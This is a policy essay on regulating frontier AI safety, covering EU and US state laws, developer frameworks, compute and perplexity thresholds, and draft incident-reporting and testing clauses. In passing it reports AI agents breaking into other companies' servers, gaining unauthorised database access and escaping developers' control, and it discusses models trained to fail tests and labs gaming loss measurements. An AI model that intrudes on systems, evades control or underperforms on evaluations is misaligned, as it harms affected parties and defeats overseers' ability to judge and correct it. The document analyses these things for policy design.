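A code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but following it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for certain other serious harms. Theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt. On acceptable risk, however, developers following the code define their own tiers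 and justify them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can therefore tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, whereas the three state laws mainly let officials act against a developer whose framework is missing, incomplete, misleading or ignored.

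| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations, open to argument | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The developer, but the Commission can object | The developer | The developer | The developer |
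| Mandatory annual audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if they could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model with a High capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels", such as giving significant help to someone developing a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie specific safeguards to levels of capability, but since version 3.0, from February 2026, it has relied more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

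These thresholds mostly use words rather than numbers, so someone has to judge whether a set of test results amounts to "significant" help. At all three companies, the final judgment belongs to the company's leaders, who have the most information about the model but also the most to lose from a delay.

A company's definitions can also differ from the law's. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition but not a risk of severe harm under OpenAI's.

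Companies can deal with this by writing a separate document for the state. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary policy. This resembles the American Bar Association's attempt in 1969 to separate lawyers' duties from their ideals. A separate document may make the binding promises clearer, but it could also let a developer keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the state can't enforce.

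### Whether developers have kept their promises

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards in case such a model pursued goals its developers didn't intend, and that OpenAI hadn't used them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

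That reading may be right, but a developer that both writes a rule and explains what it meant has an advantage over its critics. Self-serving bias could also lead it to choose the lenient reading in good faith. An outside interpreter would help even if the developer still wrote the framework.

An earlier dispute concerned when developers should publish safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish such information. Google had called the March release experimental. SB 53 now requires a report no later than deployment, but its definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer could try to use that exception for an experimental release.

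The California attorney general took a different approach in November 2026, suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone reports that the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and asks a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

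Public nuisance law is much older than AI, and nobody had to amend it to cover an agent that hacks another company. It also allows remedies far beyond a $1 million penalty. But OpenAI could complain that nobody had told it which safeguards would be enough, as Rudy Stanko did about Montana's speed law. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

European officials have been less confrontational. The European Commission says it has held technical dialogues with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and mitigate risk. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after an autonomous intrusion days before enforcement began. Private talks may fix problems faster than fines, but outsiders can't easily tell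 whether the talks have worked.

Independent reviewers have mostly given the frameworks poor marks. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, and none earned more than 35 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its December 2025 AI Safety Index.

Reviewers mainly grade how good a company's promises are, and may expect more than the law requires, so low marks aren't evidence that the company broke its promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance when they compared 16 companies' public conduct with their commitments to the White House. The companies averaged about half marks. They did worst on protecting model weights, but some may have had good security that they kept secret.

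### How a compute threshold can miss a capable model

A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. A common method multiplies the number of parameters the model uses at a time by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. With 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but about a quarter of the American one.

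This makes coverage fairly predictable, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then trained the model further to produce R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests in January 2025.

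Better training methods make such misses more likely over time. Suppose training a model with some ability takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and researchers halve that number by next year. A new model with the same ability would then need only 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the American laws wouldn't cover it.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model use more computation on each question. The state laws count later training, such as fine-tuning, but don't mention the computation used to produce training data or answer users.

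Nobody seems to have shown that developers keep models just below a threshold, as companies once did with leases. Leading developers probably have little reason to, because a smaller model could cost them more in lost business than publishing a framework would. That could change if crossing the threshold meant an expensive test or a long delay. Many developers also keep their training figures secret, so outsiders would have trouble spotting a cluster of models just below the threshold.

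### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before the training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. If a model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

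Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematics problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss or perplexity can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do.

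Under the proposal, labs would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limit would be a bright-line threshold, but the labs would still have to settle what the milestone required. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards before each step up.

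Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when developers find more efficient ways to pretrain a model. A commenter from METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks it's "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but wasn't sure it was the right measure for limiting progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

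Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. As an example, the Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability.

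A lab that reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining and spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might be more dangerous. If so, the limit would push labs towards riskier training without slowing progress.

A lab could also exploit the choice of test text. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a lab with repetitive code will get a lower figure than one with unusual code, even if their models are equally good. A lab close to the limit could switch to less predictable code and appear further from it. Labs would therefore have a reason to make their models look worse, whereas the worry with most AI tests is that developers will inflate their scores.

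A shared test would make scores comparable, but someone outside the lab would still have to run it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay included outside checks, while Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside labs.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit might miss, using models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, these models' capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the best models gained ten points a year, models held at the limit would still gain about five. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate could also be too low, because labs under a real limit would have more reason to improve later training.

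### Which thresholds and commitments have changed

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from a US executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three states later put the same number into their laws. The threshold will be more than four years old when audits begin in Illinois. The EU's lower threshold has covered more models as training runs have grown, and by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 at roughly that scale. An unchanged threshold can therefore cover more models that are no longer at the frontier while missing frontier models that were trained efficiently.

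Before passing its law, California made it harder to update. The earlier version would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, though the European Parliament and member governments can block the change.

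Lawmakers also made several requirements weaker or narrower:

| Requirement | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's audits | Lawmakers dropped audits planned from 2030 | Opposition to the bill |
| New York's coverage | A revenue test replaced one based on computing costs | Alignment with California |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Most moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Supporting standards weren't ready |

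According to the California Assembly (2025) analysis, sponsors narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents and also raised its revenue threshold. New York's earlier test covered models with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the switch to a revenue test narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations. A start-up that spends $1 billion of investors' money on training but earns little could now avoid those obligations.

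The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* records the EU's delay, which affects AI systems in areas such as hiring but not the duties for frontier models. Lawmakers passed New York's law in June 2025, but the governor didn't sign the final amendments until March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. By January 2027, about 18 months will have passed since the first vote.

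Developers can change their own requirements much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded some insider threats from the security standard that applied to the model. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead.

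Anthropic's argument could be sound, but it illustrates the drawback of letting developers write the requirements. Developers can revise a framework quickly when the technology changes, but they can revise it just as quickly when a promise becomes burdensome. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but not to get anyone's approval.

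Two proposals in the New York State Senate would reduce this freedom. *Senate Bill 10456*, introduced in May 2026, would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. *An Act to amend the general business law* concerns outside verifiers, who would check whether developers follow them.

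## How should frontier AI safety standards be drafted?

Few people outside frontier AI companies know enough to write good safety requirements, which is a problem for governments that don't want developers to set their own. To address this, *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and four colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers apply these principles, while governments urgently build the expertise to judge the developers' work. As good practices emerge, more of the requirements should become rules.

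### Choosing how specific to be

Schuett and colleagues consider each requirement separately. They set an upper limit on how specific it should be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether developers' incentives match the public's. They then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail, based on what each one knows, how quickly it can change the text, whose interests it serves, and whether anyone can oversee it.

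For example, they want quite specific duties to report information about models. Governments know roughly what to ask for, many developers already publish such information, and companies have commercial reasons to hold some of it back. Regulators collect information all the time, so they can write these duties themselves.

They reach the opposite conclusion about testing, mainly because of "elicitation", which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Testers may need to give the model software tools, reword the task or train it further. The best technique differs between models, and a developer's own staff usually know most about which one works for theirs.

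| Safety practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Abstract | Developers, overseen by regulators |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Abstract | Mainly developers |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including for model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
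| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Regulators, with standards bodies and companies on model flaws |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly specific where existing standards fit | Standards bodies, with companies' help |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, but firmer on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for topics, researchers for methods |
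| Preventing misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies, for goals only |
| Checking training data | Abstract | Developers, with recommendations from standards bodies |

Schuett and colleagues call their framework coarse and say they are very unsure about many of these placements. State lawmakers have since followed a similar pattern but have mostly left out the close oversight the proposal depends on.

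### Testing the seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions and accept that more rules might be preferable if some of them are wrong.

They assume that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly. This is now truer of some risks than others. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting California's law into practice, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A regulator can describe that danger precisely enough to write a rule about it, but nobody can yet do so for AI that fully automates AI research.

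The assumption that many safety practices are immature still looks right for testing. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nearly all current AI standards are process-based, and no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. The engineers who wrote the 1914–15 boiler code could calculate the pressure at which a shell would burst and divide it by five to set a safe limit. There is no such formula for how much a model would help a hacker, so a safety margin can't be set the same way. The assumption fits incident reporting less well, because reporting a break-in doesn't require any new science.

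Developers are probably also best placed to invent better safety practices, as the proposal assumes, because they have the staff, the money and full access to their models. But New Zealand's builders were also well placed to innovate, yet some of their new walls rotted. Schuett and colleagues add that rules discourage invention by telling developers which measures to use. This doesn't apply to rules that specify a result instead of a method, such as Florida's requirement that cited authorities exist.

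Strong evidence supports the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public's. For example, competition was one reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Schuett and colleagues aren't sure whether poor incentives make rules or principles the better choice, since a company can game a rule or read a principle leniently. In accounting, managers did both, depending on how precise the standard was. A strong audit committee or a principled auditor restrained them in some of the experiments, so poor incentives are mainly a reason to have a capable outside judge.

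Regulators still have limited expertise and information, as the proposal assumes. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and two others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Three people are too few to prove much, but governments and developers are recruiting from the same small group.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider assessment "significantly easier". But New Zealand's councils approved walls they couldn't judge, and American aviation officials took two years to approve one applicant's method. Australia's nursing-home inspectors did better with broad requirements, partly because they could ask the residents, whereas AI assessors can't ask the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. An assessor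 may easily spot a bad argument in a safety case, but noticing that the case leaves out a danger can take almost as much knowledge as writing the case. If this assumption is wrong, the principles will take effect before anyone can apply them properly.

Finally, the proposal assumes that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and they certainly have the money to do so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. But the same resources also let a firm exploit an ambiguous requirement. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could choose the interpretation under which it had complied.

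### The case for specific rules now

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, urging them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. ARI had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency wasn't enough.

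A standard can be binding without being specific, but the case for specific rules is stronger when the possible harm is large. Schuett and colleagues note that a developer might be unable to compensate everyone it harmed. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $10 billion. If fixing the problem first would cost the developer $30 billion in lost business, it has a financial reason to release anyway, even if the courts work perfectly and the delay would be well worth it for society.

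Professional bodies usually learn what a principle means from cases where something went wrong. For example, when a judge fines a lawyer for filing an invented citation, other lawyers become more careful. Learning this way works badly if the first case is a catastrophe.

Irreversible harm is, strictly speaking, a reason to check models before release, which officials could do under a principle as well as a rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. But a weak regulator needs rules it can enforce. An official with no technical training can block a release because a test report is missing, but to reject a developer's claim that its risks are acceptable, the official would have to win an argument with the developer's scientists.

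This suggests starting with more rules and relaxing them as regulators learn, the reverse of what Schuett and colleagues recommend. American nuclear regulators did roughly this, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. By then it was clear that the rules were burdensome and hadn't prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. However, the military had developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry. AI regulators would have to write their first rules knowing less than the companies.

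### The case against them

A safety rule based on a test score can only work as well as the test. Suppose each attempt a model makes at a hacking task has a 10 percent chance of success. The model will solve about 10 percent of such tasks if allowed one attempt at each and about 65 percent if allowed ten, and a determined criminal could let it try a hundred times. A rule that bans models scoring above 20 percent would therefore allow this model if the test gave it one attempt per task and ban it if the test gave it ten. Better tools or instructions can also change the score, so testers could follow a fixed procedure exactly and still underestimate the danger.

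Specific rules can also go out of date almost immediately. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computation on each question instead of relying only on a bigger training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that its smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

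Congress isn't obviously faster. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, would let officials halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that AI capabilities change significantly every few months, and concludes that specific requirements must change at the same pace or be replaced by phrases like "best practices", which give developers and auditors very little guidance.

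Detailed rules may also encourage box-ticking, as they seem to have done on oil platforms before Piper Alpha. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for specifying governance processes in detail and calls the Act's framework over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A bad test may even be worse than no test, because passing it can reassure people who would otherwise have worried.

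These objections apply much more strongly to testing than to reporting, because a developer doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to tell the government that its model broke into someone else's computer.

### How developers differ from lawyers and doctors

The professional evidence mostly concerns guidance for thousands of people doing similar work, whereas frontier AI safety standards would apply to a handful of companies. In the earlier cost example (100 to write a principle and 8 per use, against 1,000 and 2 for a rule), the rule needed 150 uses to match the principle's total cost. If six developers each release four major models a year, there are only 24 uses a year. The principle then costs 292 in the first year and the rule 1,048, so the principle looks far better.

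The result changes if mistakes do more harm. Suppose developers still misjudge the principle in one release out of 50, but each mistake causes harm of 100,000 instead of 1,000. The expected harm is now 48,000 a year, and the cost of writing the standard is trivial by comparison. A rule is worth its extra cost if it reduces the error rate from 2 percent to about 1.97 percent. But if its fixed test misses more dangers and the error rate rises to 3 percent, the rule adds 24,000 a year in expected harm. Legislators should therefore care far more about whether a frontier standard catches dangerous models than about what it costs to write.

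Frontier AI has few developers, which makes close supervision practical. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently at developers' offices, something no bar association could arrange for every law office. Regular contact could create the shared understanding that principles need, but it could also make the officials too sympathetic to the companies. Each developer is also big enough to influence the standard by acting first, like the single large bank in Kotowski and colleagues' model.

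Developers also have no equivalent of a medical board. A board can suspend one doctor, and the patients can usually find another. The closest American arrangement is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

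The accord's timetable is odd because the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December but don't have to produce control standards until January. A December 2026 report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that the "key areas" the controls must monitor are still not fully defined.

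The last big difference is how much experience regulators have to learn from. Britain's offshore regulator could learn from about 200 oil and gas leaks a year. Frontier AI has had worrying incidents but no catastrophe, and the absence of one is only weak evidence that the next model is safe. Even if each of the 24 yearly model releases had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 29 percent chance of a year without one. Regulators will have to learn mainly from near misses, so incident reporting matters more for AI than for most professions.

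### Incident reporting in three versions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 survey, breaks a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. The survey found only three provisions that set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting.

The drafts below, and those for testing, are illustrations. They would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest this threshold because it doesn't depend on how a model works. A company could try to stay below it by moving spending to affiliates, so the total should include what affiliates spend.

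As a principle:

> A developer must promptly tell the regulator about any event that suggests its models could cause serious harm.

As a rule:

> A developer must report to the regulator within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered a computer system without the owner's permission, that someone has copied a model's weights without authorisation, or that a model has contributed to a death. It must pay $100,000 for each day a report is late.

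As a mixture:

> 1. A developer must promptly tell the regulator about any event that suggests its models could cause serious harm, even if the event itself caused none.
> 2. A developer must report the events listed in the annex within 72 hours. The time runs from when any employee, contractor or automated monitor first records the event.
> 3. A developer that is unsure whether clause 1 applies can comply by sending a one-page notice within 72 hours and answering the regulator's questions.
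> 4. Every three months, a named executive must sign a list of the events the developer considered and decided not to report.
> 5. A developer must pay $100,000 for each day a report is late.
> 6. The annex expires after twelve months. If the regulator hasn't replaced it, its events remain reportable, but clause 3 stops applying.

The annex would start with the three events in the rule. The dates in the next table are rough guesses that assume each version takes effect in January 2027.

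| Version | Likely compliance failure | Likely gaming | Out of date by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers sincerely decide that a worrying event wasn't serious | Describing an escape as an expected test result | The late 2030s for the wording, but 2028 for its accepted meaning if the regulator issues no guidance |
| Rule | Monitors miss an event, so the developer never learns of it | Getting blanket permission from business partners, so that a break-in counts as authorised | Late 2028, as agents cause harm in ways the list doesn't mention |
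| Mixture | Serious warnings get lost among cautious notices | Sending many trivial notices on purpose | January 2028 for the annex, by design, and the late 2030s for clause 1 |

The rule would clearly cover the OpenAI agent that broke into another company's servers in 2026, whereas lawyers could argue about whether California's law covered it. If an agent instead persuaded a contractor to give it a password, the rule might not apply, because someone gave permission. Clause 1 of the mixture would still require a report.

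The starting point for the deadline matters as much as its length. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If the 72 hours began only when senior managers accepted that an incident had occurred, a developer could gain time by keeping a junior engineer's warning from them. Clause 2 removes that option, though staff could still avoid writing things down.

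Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If the same fault appears in 5,000 customers' systems, filing 5,000 reports would be useless, but filing only one could hide how widespread the fault is. The annex should specify one report per fault, with a running count of the systems affected.

Broad reporting triggers can be expensive for the government too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, but warns that processing mandatory reports of cyber incidents could cost one federal agency billions of dollars over ten years. Six AI developers would send far fewer reports. If each developer sent 300 a year and an official spent four hours on each report, the work would take 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. A regulator could handle that unless developers deliberately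 flooded it with reports, so it would need the power to penalise them for doing so.

### Testing before release in three versions

As a principle:

> A developer must not release a model until it has tested the model adequately for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

As a rule:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must test it on the 200 hacking tasks in the annex, giving it ten attempts at each and the software tools listed there. The developer must not release a model that solves more than 20 percent of the tasks.

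As a mixture:

> 1. A developer must not release a model, or give more than 100 of its own staff access to it, until the regulator agrees in writing that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Silence does not count as agreement.
> 2. The developer must submit a safety case, signed by a named executive, that includes the results of the tests in the annex and any other evidence of danger it knows about.
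> 3. An outside assessor, chosen by the regulator, must have at least 20 working days with the model and the same tools and computing power as the developer's own testers. The assessor must set out the best case against release.
> 4. If a developer complies fully with clauses 1 to 3 and an unforeseen danger appears later, the regulator cannot fine the developer but can still order it to withdraw the model.
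> 5. The annex and clause 4 expire every six months unless the regulator renews them. Clauses 1 to 3 continue to apply.

| Version | Likely compliance failure | Likely gaming | Out of date by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Honest testers don't bring out the model's full abilities | Calling a launch "experimental", or signing up so many customers in advance that a ban looks unreasonable | The 2040s for the wording, though its practical meaning may stay unclear until a first enforcement case, perhaps in 2029 |
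| Rule | The developer runs every test and misses a danger that has nothing to do with hacking | Training the model to fail the listed tasks | Late 2027, when ordinary coding models may exceed 20 percent |
| Mixture | Assessors accept a polished argument that they can't fully check | Presenting a new model as a minor update | July 2027 for the annex, by design, and the 2040s for clause 1 |

Once useful coding models exceed the rule's limit, the government must either ban them all or raise the limit, and it will probably raise it. This could happen every year, until the limit reflected what companies wanted to sell rather than what was safe.

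The mixture of principles and rules covers use inside the company because an unreleased model can also do damage. The SAFE AI Act would likewise require tests before internal deployment. Because the threshold is set at exactly 100 staff, some developers would probably give access to 99. That would do limited harm if those staff couldn't connect the model to the internet or let it run unsupervised, so the annex should prohibit them from doing either.

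"Acceptably low" remains the hardest phrase in the draft to define. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that society should choose acceptable failure rates through public deliberation, not leave the choice to engineers and companies alone. This could work for safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. If the public accepted one failure in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the filter met the target. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers will look for requests unlike those tested. Testing also can't establish the overall chance of catastrophe this way, since nobody can run thousands of trials of that. For now, the regulator could set numerical targets for individual safeguards and keep "acceptably low" as a principle for judging overall risk.

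### Making the repairs work

Safety cases, outside assessors, safe harbours and expiry dates all appear in the testing mixture, and each has failed somewhere in the professions.

The people preparing the Nimrod aircraft's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe. To prevent the same mistake, Clause 3 pays an assessor to argue against releasing the model. The assessor could still miss a danger, but would have no reason to avoid looking for one.

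Assessors also need independence from developers. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can survive losing one, though auditors in Nelson and colleagues' survey were still less likely to demand corrections from larger clients. An AI assessor with six possible clients would lose a sixth of its market by upsetting one. The regulator should therefore choose the assessor and pay it from a levy on all developers. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both rely on independent verification organisations, which will have this problem if developers can choose which one to hire.

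The cost is manageable. If a team of ten spends 20 working days on each of 24 models, the work takes 4,800 person-days a year, or about 22 full-time experts. The regulator could also have a second team assess six of the models without conferring with the first, as in the Australian nursing-home study. That would raise the total to about 27 experts and show whether assessors agree about what is acceptably safe. Finding 27 people with the right skills may be harder than paying them, since the developers want to hire them too. If the regulator can't find enough, releases will slow, but that is better than approving models nobody has understood.

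A safe harbour gives developers a reason to cooperate, but they may stop looking for danger once they have met its conditions. Clause 2 is meant to prevent this by requiring them to disclose everything they know, and clause 4 protects them only from fines. A developer could still avoid learning bad news, so the assessor should ask which tests the developer's staff proposed and managers rejected.

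Expiry dates can also become a formality. American officials granted four extensions of their temporary exemption for prescribing controlled drugs remotely, and a busy AI regulator could renew an old annex just as easily. Under the testing draft, the regulator should have to publish a short list of the past six months' serious incidents before each renewal and say whether the annex's tests had given any warning of them. If the tests had missed most of those incidents, the regulator should have to replace the tests or explain publicly why it was keeping them.
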